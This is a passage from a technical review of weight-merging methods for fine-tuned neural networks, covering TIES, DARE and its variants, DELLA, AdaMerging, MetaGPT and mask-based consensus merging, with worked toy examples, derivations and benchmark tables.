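| Sum | 9 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Chosen sign | + | + | + | none |
| TIES | 9 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| Plain average | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

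TIES keeps A's full change to the first weight because it removes B's −1 and C's 1 before averaging. On the second weight, the changes from A and C are both positive and total 11, while B's is −8, so TIES averages only A and C, which gives 5.5.

B's fine-tuning lowered the second weight by 8, but the merged model raises it by 5.5, which leaves it 13.5 away from B's value. The plain average is only 9 away, and the unchanged base weight is closer still, at 8. The sign-flipping experiment fairly represents what TIES does to the losing side of a conflict, since the merged weight ends up on the opposite side of its starting value from B's.

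When two specialists change a parameter in opposite directions, TIES keeps the larger change and discards the smaller one. For example, changes of 5 and −6 merge to −6, but if the second change had been −4, the result would have been 5. The average would have moved only from −0.5 to 0.5. TIES can therefore react sharply to small differences between training runs when the opposing changes are close in size.

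The plain average also has the smallest possible total squared distance to the specialists, so TIES can never beat it by that measure. On the second weight, the total is 183 for TIES and 122 for the average. If every specialist's loss grew with squared distance at the same rate for every weight, the plain average would be the best merge. TIES is better only if that assumption is badly wrong, for instance if most specialists' losses barely depend on the weights that fine-tuning hardly changed, or if a merge that works well for two specialists' tasks is worth more than a compromise that works well for none.

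The coefficient λ isn't comparable between the two methods because task arithmetic applies it to a sum and TIES applies it to a mean. Where only one specialist has a large change to a weight, both methods apply that change at full strength when λ = 1. Where five specialists all raised a weight by about the same amount, the sum is five times too large, while the TIES mean is about right. This advantage of TIES is unrelated to sign conflicts.

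### Scores

Yadav and colleagues tested TIES on the eleven T0-3B specialists, on fully fine-tuned versions of two T5 models, and on the CLIP image models that Ilharco and colleagues had used. The seven T5 tasks covered question answering, paraphrase detection, story completion and working out what a pronoun refers to. The table gives average scores on the tasks in each merge. "Tuned" means the method used held-out validation data, for example to choose λ. The fixed settings are λ = 0.4 for task arithmetic, and λ = 1 with 20% of entries kept for TIES.

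| | T0-3B, (IA)³ | T5-base | T5-large | CLIP, smaller | CLIP, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks merged | 11 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Specialists | 71.4 | 82.8 | 88.8 | 90.5 | 94.2 |
| Joint training | 73.1 | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.9 | 93.5 |
| Plain average | 58.0 | 65.9 | 59.6 | 65.8 | 79.6 |
| Fisher merging, tuned | 62.2 | 68.9 | 64.6 | 68.3 | 82.2 |
| RegMean, tuned | 58.0 | 71.2 | 73.2 | 71.8 | 83.7 |
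| Task arithmetic, tuned | 63.9 | 73.2 | 73.3 | 70.1 | 84.5 |
| TIES, tuned | 66.4 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| Task arithmetic, fixed | – | 73.2 | 73.5 | 60.4 | 83.3 |
| TIES, fixed | – | 69.7 | 74.4 | 72.4 | 86.0 |

With tuning, TIES was the best merging method in all five settings. Its largest lead was on T5-large, where it scored 76.9 and task arithmetic scored 73.3. The specialists scored 88.8, so TIES retained 86.6% of their performance and task arithmetic retained 82.5%.

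TIES still scored 11.9 points below the specialists and nearly as far below joint training. Joint training scored 88.1, so one network could do all seven tasks almost as well as seven separate ones. TIES recovered less than a quarter of what task arithmetic had lost. Across the five settings, it removed between 7% (T5-base) and 33% (T0-3B) of task arithmetic's shortfall against the specialists. Either dilution and sign conflicts cause most of the damage and TIES only partly repairs them, or most of the loss has some other cause. These scores aren't enough to tell which.

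The fixed settings matter to anyone who merges downloaded models without data to tune on. TIES usually performed better than task arithmetic with them. On the smaller CLIP model, task arithmetic dropped from 70.1 to 60.4 without tuning, while TIES dropped only from 73.6 to 72.4. T5-base was the exception, where TIES fell to 69.7, 3.5 points below task arithmetic. Yadav and colleagues had chosen the fixed settings from the (IA)³ results, and those settings didn't suit every model.

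The merged T5 models also did better than the base model on six tasks that none of the fine-tuned models had trained on. T5-large scored 27.6 before any fine-tuning, 32.3 after merging with task arithmetic, 36.0 with RegMean and 40.4 with TIES. The gains were smaller for T5-base, which rose from 31.1 to 35.3 with TIES.

Yadav and colleagues also merged different subsets of the T5-large specialists and averaged the retention. With two tasks, both TIES and task arithmetic lost almost no performance. Both declined as the number of tasks grew to seven, but task arithmetic declined faster.

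Plain averaging lost about 10% with two tasks. Averaging two specialists is equivalent to task arithmetic with λ = 1/2, so a larger coefficient was enough to recover the loss without resolving any sign conflicts.

The results are similar when all the models have the same task. For each of three text classification tasks, Yadav and colleagues merged ten BERT models that other people had fine-tuned and shared online. On RTE, the small inference test that Matena and Raffel had also used, plain averaging scored 59.9, task arithmetic 71.8 and TIES 72.2. Changing the coefficient added 11.9 points, and the steps specific to TIES added another 0.4. On the other two tasks, TIES scored 0.8 points higher than task arithmetic on one and 0.4 lower on the other.

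### Signs taken from joint training

Yadav and colleagues also tested how well TIES would work if it chose better signs. They trained one model jointly on all eleven T0-3B tasks and computed its task vector. They then merged the specialists with TIES, but used the signs of the joint model's task vector instead of choosing signs by size. They call these "oracle" signs, because someone merging models wouldn't normally have them. The average score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, slightly above the specialists' 71.4 and close to the joint model's 73.1.

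The sizes of the changes can therefore come from separately trained specialists rather than joint training, provided that the signs come from another source. The result also points to a weakness in the sign election. Choosing signs by total size left the merge at 66.4, so the elected signs must have differed from the joint model's in ways that affected performance.

It's tempting to conclude that sign conflicts were the main cause of the loss all along, but the test doesn't prove this, because the signs reveal so much about the joint model. Take two vectors whose entries follow the same bell curve and whose sizes are unrelated. If their signs are unrelated too, the cosine between them is about zero. If they share every sign, it is

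$$\frac{(\mathbb{E}|x|)^2}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]}=\frac{2}{\pi}\approx0.64$$

Copying the joint model's signs would therefore move a merge much closer to the joint model, even if the sizes were random. The *ComPEFT* results suggest the same thing, since signs and one shared size were nearly enough to reproduce a fine-tuned model. Oracle signs should therefore help a great deal, whatever caused the original loss.

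The oracle also needs the data and the training run that merging is supposed to avoid, and anyone who has the joint model can use it instead of merging. Estimating the signs from validation data might be a practical, less demanding alternative, and the abstract of *TIES-Merging* reports that it could improve the merge further. But this would give up part of the method's appeal, which is that it can run on the weights alone.

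### Which steps matter

TIES changes several things about task arithmetic at once, so its scores don't show which change helped. Yadav and colleagues removed one step at a time and measured the result on validation data. The table lists their scores and the effect of each removal on the toy example, whose TIES result was (9, 5.5, 5.5, 0).

| | Toy example | T5-base | T0-3B, (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
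| Full TIES | (9, 5.5, 5.5, 0) | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| No trimming | (5, 5.5, 5, 0) | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| No sign election | (9, 1, 5.5, 0) | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| No disjoint mean | (3, 5.5, 3.7, 0) | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| No scaling (λ = 1) | (9, 5.5, 5.5, 0) | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Without trimming, C's trivial change of 1 is averaged with A's 9 because they have the same sign, and the result is 5. Without the election, the second weight's change falls to 1 because all three conflicting changes go into the mean. Without the disjoint mean, the trimmed zeros count again, so A's 9 shrinks to 3, while the second weight's change stays at 5.5 because all three specialists changed that weight a lot. A larger λ can't correct this because it would scale up both changes.

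Every step helped, but trimming and sign election, which give the method its name and its theory, helped least. Removing sign election lowered the score by 1.4 points on T5-base and 1.1 on T0-3B. Removing the disjoint mean lowered it by 1.9 and 3.2, and fixing the coefficient λ at 1 lowered it by 2.5 and 5.2. The disjoint mean and λ both affect the size of the merged changes, and task arithmetic already tunes λ.

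Removing the trimming step lowered the score on T0-3B by only 0.1 points. This is odd because the same specialists had supplied the main evidence for redundant changes. Four fifths of their changes could be removed, yet leaving them in the merge did almost no harm. Evidently, a change can be useless to its own specialist without interfering with the others.

Khan and colleagues ran a similar test on Laya, merging four specialists trained to handle rewritten option names, sort personnel requests, ignore instructions planted in the text, and handle long inputs. They measured what share of each specialist's gain over the plain fine-tuned model survived the merge. TIES at its usual settings kept 64%, election without trimming 59%, the plain average 52%, and trimming without election 31%. Trimming without election also changed fewer of the model's decisions than the plain average did, so it may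 have moved the weights too little. The uncertainty is large, since retraining one of the four specialists with a different random seed changed the plain average's result by up to 8 points.

In the same experiments, simply adding the four vectors with a well-chosen coefficient worked almost as well as TIES. Adding them at full strength (a coefficient of 1) lowered general accuracy by 9 points and kept 42% of the gains. At half strength, the plain sum kept 75% of the gains, and general accuracy was slightly above the plain fine-tuned model's. The best TIES setting kept 76%, with the same general accuracy. TIES was much less sensitive to a poor choice of coefficient, however, and lost no general accuracy with a coefficient of 1. Khan and colleagues chose the best settings using the test questions, so the 75% and 76% figures are optimistic. They also tested only a small model that answers multiple-choice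 questions, which is a narrow basis for judging merges of language models.

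## Dropping changes at random with DARE (late 2023 to early 2025)

TIES removes the smallest changes in each task vector and keeps the largest. A few months later, in November 2023, Yu, Yu and colleagues first released *Language Models are Super Mario* (2024), which introduced a simpler method that does not depend on their size. They deleted 90% of a specialist's changes at random, multiplied the rest by ten, and got a model that performed about as well as before. They called the method DARE, for "drop and rescale", and proposed it as a preparatory step for any merging method.

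DARE has one setting, the drop rate p. It replaces each entry d of the task vector with

$$\hat d=\begin{cases}0 & \text{with probability } p\\[4pt] \dfrac{d}{1-p} & \text{with probability } 1-p\end{cases}$$

At p = 0.9, specialist A's change of 9 to the first weight in the toy example becomes 90 one time in ten and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is still 9. The same holds for the output of a linear layer, which is a weighted sum of its inputs xⱼ. Write wⱼ for the base model's weights leading to one output h, and dⱼ for the specialist's changes to them. Then

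$$\mathbb{E}[\hat h]=\sum_j\big(w_j+\mathbb{E}[\hat d_j]\big)x_j=\sum_j(w_j+d_j)\,x_j=h$$

This is an average over many random draws, but a user makes only one, so the spread matters too. The variance of a single rescaled change is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat d)=(1-p)\frac{d^2}{(1-p)^2}-d^2=\frac{p}{1-p}\,d^2$$

At p = 0.9 the variance is 9d², so the standard deviation is three times the change. At p = 0.99 the variance is 99d², and the standard deviation is almost ten times as large as the change.

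Almost every weight therefore ends up far from its proper value. The layer can still work because it adds up thousands of these errors, which partly cancel. If 4,096 inputs change an output by the same amount in the same direction, the error in the total change is typically about 5% at p = 0.9 and 16% at p = 0.99. If the contributions have mixed signs and mostly cancel, the error can be larger than the change that fine-tuning made to that output. Such an error is harmless only if it is small compared with the whole output, including the base model's part.

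### Tests on single models

Yu and colleagues tested DARE on the Wizard models, which have 7 to 70 billion weights and are fine-tuned for following instructions (WizardLM), mathematics (WizardMath) or programming (WizardCoder). Dropping 90% of the changes usually reduced performance only slightly. With 99% dropped, WizardMath-70B still did well on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but the 7B and 13B versions failed. Larger models could generally lose more of their changes before performance fell, but WizardLM-70B got much worse at following instructions with 90% dropped.

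Rescaling was essential. Without it, dropping even 30% or 40% of the changes noticeably harmed the model. When 90% of WizardMath-7B's changes were dropped and the rest rescaled, its internal activations had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with those of the original specialist, compared with about 0.68 without rescaling. Dropping 90% without rescaling takes the model most of the way back to the base model, so the shared base weights alone can't explain DARE's high similarity.

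Keeping the largest changes, as TIES does, worked less well than random dropping in most of these tests, especially at high drop rates, and rescaling made the results worse. With 70% of the changes removed from 7B models, magnitude pruning (removing the smallest changes) scored 46.70 on GSM8K without rescaling and 0.37 with it. The largest 30% of changes make up far more than 30% of the total, so multiplying them by 3.3 overshoots the original total. Random dropping avoids this because the changes it keeps make up about 30% of the total.

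Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), two of whom had also worked on DARE, generalized it in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*. They multiplied a random share p of the changes by a number k and the others by (1 − kp)/(1 − p), which keeps the expected change the same. DARE is the case k = 0, and a negative k reverses the sign of the selected changes. With moderate k and p, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, performed about as well after the edit as before.

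This seems to contradict the sign-flipping experiment behind TIES, but Yadav and colleagues flipped the largest changes without compensating elsewhere. A wrong sign on one weight may matter little if the other changes make up for it.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the selection has to be random. Choosing all the negative changes left the GSM8K score at 74 to 76. Choosing by the product of each change and its gradient, which estimates the change's effect on the loss, reduced the score below 1 in five of six settings. The selection therefore doesn't need to be random, as long as it is unrelated to how each change affects the loss.

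### Why dropping might help a merge

Merging with DARE means applying it to each specialist separately and then combining the results with an existing method. Yu and colleagues hypothesized that this reduces interference because the specialists' sparse changes rarely affect the same weight. At p = 0.9, the probability that two specialists both keep their change to a given weight is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

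However, the expected weights of a task-arithmetic merge stay exactly the same:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\theta_0+\lambda\sum_i\hat\tau_i\Big]=\theta_0+\lambda\sum_i\tau_i$$

DARE only adds random noise to this merge. Suppose A raises each weight in a group by 6 and B lowers each of the same weights by 8. After DARE, a few of the weights rise by 60 and a few others fall by 80. Hardly any weight now receives both changes, but the changes still oppose each other in the layer output they share.

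With TIES, dropping does change the expected result, because TIES chooses between conflicting changes instead of adding them. Take two specialists, and let τ_TIES be their TIES merge without trimming. With probability p(1 − p), only the first specialist keeps its change to a given weight, and TIES passes on τ₁/(1 − p). This contributes pτ₁ to the expected value, and the second specialist likewise contributes pτ₂. With probability (1 − p)² both keep their changes, which contributes (1 − p)τ_TIES. The total is

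$$\mathbb{E}[\tau_{\text{DARE+TIES}}]=p\,(\tau_1+\tau_2)+(1-p)\,\tau_{\text{TIES}}$$

For changes of 6 and −8, TIES alone gives −8, while task arithmetic gives their plain sum, −2. Adding DARE to TIES with a drop rate of p = 0.9 gives an expected result of −2.6. The higher the drop rate, the closer TIES comes to task arithmetic. Combining DARE and TIES is common. For example, Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists the combination among the company's merging methods, with random dropping in place of trimming.

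### Merges of WizardLM, WizardMath and a code model

Yu and colleagues merged three specialists built on Meta's Llama-2-13B: WizardLM, WizardMath and a small coding model, llama-2-13b-code-alpaca. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers over reference answers, and HumanEval has 164 short programming problems. The "best source" column gives the highest score on each benchmark among the merged specialists that Yu and colleagues tested on it.

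| Merge and test | Best source | Task arithmetic | With DARE | TIES | With DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardLM + WizardMath | | | | | |
| AlpacaEval | 67.20 | 67.04 | 67.45 | 68.63 | 68.70 |
| GSM8K | 64.22 | 66.34 | 66.26 | 15.77 | 36.16 |
| WizardLM + code | | | | | |
| AlpacaEval | 67.20 | 68.07 | 67.83 | 63.63 | 67.15 |
| HumanEval | 36.59 | 31.70 | 35.98 | 0.0 | 18.29 |
| All three | | | | | |
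| AlpacaEval | 67.20 | 69.03 | 69.28 | 65.91 | 72.50 |
| GSM8K | 64.22 | 58.45 | 56.48 | 62.55 | 58.00 |
| HumanEval | 36.59 | 18.29 | 23.17 | 21.95 | 29.27 |

The often quoted rise in WizardLM's GSM8K score from 2.2 to about 66 came from merging it with WizardMath by task arithmetic, not from DARE. The merged model scored 66.26 with DARE and 66.34 without it, and WizardMath scored 64.22 by itself.

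The starting score of 2.2 is also doubtful. When *DELLA-Merging* (Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) used GPT-4 to grade the answers instead of a program that extracts the final number, WizardLM scored 45.9 and WizardMath 63.5. WizardLM could probably already solve many of these problems, but gave its answers in a form that the earlier grading missed.

Yu and colleagues report 17 scores for task arithmetic, including results on two further benchmarks and for a merge of WizardMath with the code model. Adding DARE raised eleven of these scores and lowered six. The average gain was 0.8 points. The two largest gains, 4.3 and 4.9 points on HumanEval, correspond to seven and eight more problems solved.

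The three-way merge lost skills with or without DARE. Under task arithmetic, the GSM8K score fell from 64.22 to 58.45, and DARE lowered it further to 56.48. On MATH, a harder set of problems, WizardMath scored 14.02, while the merge scored 9.88 without DARE and 10.16 with it. On HumanEval, the merge scored half of WizardLM's 36.59, and DARE recovered about a quarter of the loss. The coding model scored only 23.78, so comparing the merge with that model alone misses most of the loss.

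DARE helped TIES more, by 5.0 points on average. About three quarters of the total gain came from three scores that were very low with TIES alone. One was 15.77 on GSM8K. The other two were scores of 0.0 on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of programming problems, from the merge of WizardLM with the code model. DARE raised those two scores to 18.29 and 26.40, still below the 31.70 and 32.40 that task arithmetic had scored without DARE.

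Yu and colleagues argue that DARE helps TIES because trimming then removes entries that are already zero instead of small but useful changes. Results from Deep and colleagues suggest that sign election did more damage than trimming. When they merged WizardLM with the same code model by task arithmetic, the merged model scored 33.2 on MBPP. It scored 0 when they added sign election without trimming, and 32.8 when they added both sign election and random dropping. This fits the formula above, in which dropping moves TIES back toward task arithmetic.

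In Deep and colleagues' three two-model merges, the average score without sign election was almost the same whether they dropped changes at random (49.0), kept the largest (49.3), or dropped nothing (49.7). With election, the average was 48.6 when they dropped nothing and 56.5 when they dropped changes at random. DARE therefore improved these merges only when combined with sign election.

The three-way results are harder to interpret. Deep and colleagues report 0 on MBPP for task arithmetic even without election, while Yu and colleagues had measured 29.80 for a merge of the same three models.

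DARE also became popular through public leaderboards. Yu and colleagues merged two 7B models into one that ranked first among models of its size on the Open LLM Leaderboard in January 2024, with an average of 75.49 over six tests. One of the two source models had scored 75.29. They used a drop rate of 0.5, which leaves changes from both models at about a quarter of the parameters, and did not report results for a merge without DARE.

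### More models and higher drop rates

Deep and colleagues searched over drop rates using their own variant of DARE, combined with sign election, and found that 0.5 was best for three of their four merges and 0.7 for the fourth. When they merged WizardLM with WizardMath, the GSM8K score fell from 64.5 at a drop rate of 0.5 to 45.5 at 0.9, although WizardMath alone lost nothing at 0.9. If DARE worked by reducing interference between specialists, higher drop rates should have produced better merges until the specialists themselves began to fail. Raising the drop rate from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the chance that both models keep a change to the same weight from 25% to 1%, but it also increases the variance of each change ninefold.

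The fourth merge, WizardLM with the code model, shows how dropping interacts with sign election. Its MBPP score was 0 at drop rates of 0.1 and 0.3, 15.2 at 0.5, 34.0 at 0.7 and 26.2 at 0.9. Raising the drop rate to 0.7 undid the harm from sign election, but by 0.9 the noise from dropping did more harm than good.

With more models the noise adds up. *EMR-Merging* (2024) reports results for eight models fine-tuned on the language-understanding tasks in the GLUE benchmark. These are the averages for task arithmetic over the eight tasks:

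| Share of changes dropped | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66.7 | 67.3 | 67.0 | 61.1 | 46.7 | 31.5 |

The scores point to noise as the cause of the failure, although *EMR-Merging* attributes it to conflicts that are hard to avoid with so many models. Overlap does increase with the number of models, but the scores fell as overlap became rarer. At least two of the eight models keep a given weight's change 96% of the time at p = 0.5 and 19% of the time at p = 0.9, and the merge was far better at p = 0.5. RegMean was even more sensitive, and its average dropped from 70.0 to 41.4 when DARE removed just 10% of the changes.

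Yu and colleagues had tested DARE on similar models and found average gains of 0.36% to 0.84% for four merging methods and an average loss of 0.03% for RegMean. However, they chose the best of nine drop rates each time, and trying that many settings can produce a small gain by luck.

Khan and colleagues got a similar result with Laya. Dropping and rescaling recovered none of the general accuracy that Laya lost when they added four task vectors at full strength, and the best setting they tried scored 0.4 points below the plain sum. Dropping 90% of the changes without rescaling, equivalent on average to a merge coefficient of 0.1, reduced the surviving share of the specialists' gains from 42% to 22%.

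### Large changes and DAREx

The merges above used a weak coding model because DARE didn't work on the strong one, WizardCoder-Python-13B, which scored 63.41 on HumanEval. That model was fine-tuned from Code Llama, which Meta had made by further pretraining Llama 2 on 500 billion tokens of code-related data. Merging WizardCoder with WizardLM and WizardMath requires measuring its changes from Llama 2. When Yu and colleagues did that and dropped only 10% of the changes, its HumanEval score fell to 0.0.

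WizardCoder's changes are usually within 0.0002 when measured from Code Llama, but when measured from Llama 2 they are often above 0.01 and can reach about 0.03. Yu and colleagues concluded that DARE works when changes stay within about 0.002. The variance formula helps explain why. Dropping 10% of changes of size 0.03 produces a standard deviation of 0.01, while dropping 90% of changes of size 0.002 produces only 0.006. Other methods are also limited in this way. *Extend Model Merging from Fine-Tuned to Pre-Trained Large Language Models* (2024) found that existing merging methods generally struggled to absorb the skills of models with continued pretraining.

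Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DARE the Extreme*, analyzed these failures by bounding the error in a layer's output. Write cⱼ = dⱼxⱼ for the contribution of one changed weight to the output. For drop rates above one half, they proved that with probability at least 1 − γ,

$$|\hat h-h|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2p}{1-p}}\;\sqrt{\sum_j c_j^2}\;\sqrt{\log\frac{2}{\gamma}}$$

The first factor depends only on the drop rate and rises from 4.2 at p = 0.9 to 14.1 at p = 0.99. The second depends on the size of the changes and of the inputs they multiply. DARE can therefore fail because it drops too much or because the changes are too large. Deng and colleagues propose a remedy for each and call the resulting methods DAREx.

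For high drop rates, DAREx-q multiplies the surviving changes by 1/q, with q larger than 1 − p, so that it enlarges them less than DARE does. The expected output is then slightly wrong, but it varies less. The value of q that minimizes the expected squared error of a single output makes the trade-off explicit:

$$q=(1-p)+p\,\frac{\sum_j c_j^2}{\big(\sum_j c_j\big)^2}$$

When the contributions mostly add up, the fraction is small and DARE's own factor is nearly right, but the more they cancel, the larger the fraction is and the less the survivors need to be enlarged. Deng and colleagues choose q by testing values on labeled examples, or by running one batch of unlabeled text through the model and minimizing the change in its final layer. With 99% of the changes dropped from BERT, the best factors were about 56 and 30 on two tasks, instead of DARE's 100.

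The table shows results at a drop rate of 99%, with q chosen using labeled examples. SST-2 tests sentiment classification, where guessing scores about 50, and CoLA tests whether a model can tell if a sentence is grammatical.

| | All changes kept | DARE | DAREx-q |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 90.25 | 51.00 | 89.60 |
| BERT, CoLA | 56.24 | 4.25 | 53.12 |
| WizardMath-7B, GSM8K | 54.90 | 0.00 | 35.63 |
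| MetaMath-7B, GSM8K | 65.50 | 0.00 | 34.87 |

The 7B models still lost a third to almost half of their scores. At a drop rate of 95%, WizardMath-7B scored 47.10 with DARE and about 50 with DAREx-q.

To handle large parameter changes, Deng and colleagues add a penalty during fine-tuning on the model's distance from the base model. BERT trained this way scored 57.24 on CoLA with 99% of its changes dropped, compared with 59.27 with all of them kept. The method does not help with a specialist model that someone else has already trained.

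In that case they recommend choosing which changes to keep by importance. Their example is a 7B mathematics model trained on two large datasets, with an average change of 0.017, more than twenty times that of MetaMath-7B. The model scored 64.5 on GSM8K before any changes were removed. With 30% of them removed, it scored 0 using DARE and 61.0 using magnitude pruning. With 50% removed, it scored 47.5 using magnitude pruning and 54.5 using a version that also accounts for input size. Random dropping works better than magnitude pruning when changes are small, but much worse when they are large.

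Deng and colleagues tested single models rather than merges. In a task-arithmetic merge, DAREx-q with one shared value of q adds nothing beyond ordinary tuning of the merge coefficient λ, because replacing DARE's rescaling factor 1/(1 − p) with 1/q has the same effect as lowering λ.

### DELLA

Deep and colleagues had taken a middle course between random dropping and magnitude pruning. Their method, DELLA, still drops changes at random but is more likely to drop small ones. It ranks the n changes in each row of a weight matrix from largest (r = 0) to smallest (r = n − 1), and sets the drop probability of each to

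$$p_i=p-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,r_i$$

where p is roughly the average drop rate and ε controls how much the probability depends on rank. A surviving change is divided by its own 1 − pᵢ, so its expected value is still correct. DARE is the case ε = 0. After dropping, DELLA elects signs and averages the agreeing changes, as TIES does.

In the toy example, A's changes were 9, 6, 4 and −1. With p = 0.5 and ε = 0.2, their drop probabilities are 0.40, 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55. If the 9 survives, it becomes 15, and a surviving −1 becomes about −2.2. Since the variance of each change is proportional to its square, dropping the large ones less often reduces the total noise, here by 17% compared with DARE dropping all four at the same average rate.

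Across four merges of the Wizard models and the code model, DELLA averaged 1.2 points more than DARE and 3.6 more than TIES. It also beat "task arithmetic" by an average of 11.1 points, but that baseline included the sign election that had reduced the MBPP score to 0. DELLA's lead over DARE is small compared with DARE's random variation. When Deep and colleagues applied DARE to WizardMath alone at nine drop rates from 0.3 to 0.94, the model's GSM8K score varied between 59.7 and 65.8 with no clear trend.

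## Masks, tuned coefficients and singular vectors (2023 to 2025)

In Yadav and colleagues' tests, the merge coefficient mattered more than any other part of TIES, yet most merges use the same value for every specialist and every layer. Giving each specialist its own coefficient makes the search on labeled examples much longer. Three specialists with a hundred candidate values each give a million combinations to test.

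### Choosing coefficients without labels

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaMerging*, replaced the search with training. Their method gives each layer of each specialist its own coefficient and leaves the task vectors themselves fixed. For layer l, the merged weights are

$$\theta^{l}=\theta_0^{l}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i^{l}\,\tau_i^{l}$$

Training normally needs correct answers, but AdaMerging only tries to make the merged model's predictions more confident. If a classifier assigns probability p_c to class c, the entropy of its prediction is

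$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$$

AdaMerging starts all coefficients at 0.3 and adjusts them for 500 steps to lower the total entropy of the merged model's predictions on unlabeled test inputs from all the tasks. Entropy is lower when a prediction is more confident. For example, a 50–50 prediction between two classes has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99–1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06.

Yang and colleagues justify minimizing entropy by showing that inputs with lower entropy also had lower loss, with a rank correlation of 0.87 across eight image tasks. But confident predictions can be wrong, and a model could reach zero entropy by giving the same answer to every input. Adjusting only the coefficients makes this harder, though accuracy can still fall on some tasks. In one test on noisy images, AdaMerging raised average accuracy over four tasks from 56.1% to 62.8%, while accuracy on one set of satellite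 photographs fell from 49.1% to 30.8%.

On the eight CLIP tasks that Ilharco and colleagues used, task arithmetic with λ = 0.3 scored 69.1%. AdaMerging raised this to 71.1% by learning one coefficient per specialist and to 80.1% by learning one per layer, compared with 88.9% for joint training. With the larger CLIP model, learning a coefficient for each layer raised accuracy from 84.5% to 90.8%. The early layers generally got smaller coefficients, so they stayed closer to the base model. All of these tests used image classifiers, and AdaMerging learned its coefficients from the same test inputs it was scored on.

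Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MetaGPT*, object that AdaMerging has to load all the models at once, which is very expensive for large language models. They compute one coefficient per specialist from the task vectors alone. The derivation starts from the distance between the merged model and specialist i. If the task vectors are orthogonal, the squared distance is

$$\lVert\theta_{\text{merged}}-\theta_i\rVert^2=(1-\lambda_i)^2\lVert\tau_i\rVert^2+\sum_{k\ne i}\lambda_k^2\lVert\tau_k\rVert^2$$

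Zhou and colleagues bound the loss increase on task i by a constant times ‖τᵢ‖² times this distance. Adding up the bounds, with the same constant for every task, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda_i=\frac{\lVert\tau_i\rVert^2}{\sum_k\lVert\tau_k\rVert^2}$$

These coefficients add up to 1, so MetaGPT is a weighted average that favors the specialists that moved furthest from the base model. If all the task vectors have the same length, the weights are equal. In the toy example, the squared lengths are 134 for A, 91 for B and 62 for C, which give coefficients of about 0.47, 0.32 and 0.22.

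The derivation also assumes that the model's outputs change linearly with its weights, and that the gradient on each task is proportional to that task's vector. If both assumptions held exactly, orthogonal task vectors couldn't interfere, and the best coefficient would be 1 for every specialist. MetaGPT gets smaller values only because its bound penalizes movement in every direction, including directions that would be harmless under these assumptions. The formula is therefore better judged by its results than by its derivation.

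Zhou and colleagues merged a chat model, a mathematics model and a coding model, and averaged the merged model's scores on six benchmarks. With Llama-2-7B, MetaGPT scored 31.51 and the best rival, DARE, scored 30.72. The margins were smaller with Mistral-7B (0.23 points) and Llama-2-13B (0.14 points). Even the Llama-2-7B gain mostly combined better mathematics with worse programming. MetaGPT scored 7.6 points above DARE on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, but 3.2 points below it on MBPP and 1.8 below it on HumanEval, which both test programming.

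### Finding the weights each task needs

A coefficient scales all of a specialist's changes, or all of those in one layer. A mask marks which individual changes to keep, using a zero or a one for each weight. TIES bases its mask on the size of each change, while DARE picks changes at random. Several methods from 2024 use estimates of which weights matter to which task.

In *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024) first tested whether overlapping changes cause the loss. They randomly divided a CLIP model's weights into eight equal groups and fine-tuned eight specialists, each allowed to change only its own group. No two specialists changed the same weight, so sign conflicts were impossible and the sum of the task vectors preserved every change. Task arithmetic still kept only 76.6% of the specialists' accuracy, compared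 with the 77.0% it kept for ordinary specialists.

This result casts doubt on the explanation behind TIES. If conflicting changes to the same weight caused most of the loss, removing every such conflict should have recovered most of it. Wang and colleagues conclude that a specialist's own changes survive, but the other seven specialists alter the features the network computes, which those changes rely on. The experiment covered only image classifiers, and ordinary fine-tuning may add conflicts of its own.

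They then tried to recover each specialist from the sum of ordinary task vectors, τ_sum. Keeping an entry of the sum leaves an error of |τ_sum − τᵢ|, while setting it to zero leaves an error of |τᵢ|. The best mask therefore keeps an entry when the first error is no larger than the second. Wang and colleagues add an adjustable factor sᵢ, which they choose by testing on held-out examples:

$$m_i^{(j)}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\tau_i^{(j)}|\ge s_i\,|\tau_{\text{sum}}^{(j)}-\tau_i^{(j)}|\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

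The sum of T5-large task vectors averaged 86.8 on seven language tasks when a separate mask was applied for each task, slightly above the specialists' 85.9. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that merging doesn't erase what the specialists learned. But the masks may hold some of that information, since each has one bit per weight and is made by comparing the sum with the specialist. *ComPEFT* had already shown that a specialist can be reproduced from little more than the signs of its large weight changes.

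Consensus task arithmetic uses the masks to build a single model. It keeps an entry of the sum only if at least two tasks' masks include it, then applies a merge coefficient as usual:

$$\tau_{\text{consensus}}^{(j)}=\begin{cases}\tau_{\text{sum}}^{(j)} & \text{if } \sum_i m_i^{(j)}\ge 2\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues call weights in no mask "catastrophic". They call weights in just one mask "selfish" because these help one task and can disturb all the others. In the toy example, τ_sum is (9, 3, 15, 0). With sᵢ = 0.4 throughout, only A's mask includes the first weight, and at least two masks include the second and third, so consensus merging gives (0, 3, 15, 0). It removes A's change of 9 because no other specialist made a large change to that weight, which is also why TIES kept the change in full.

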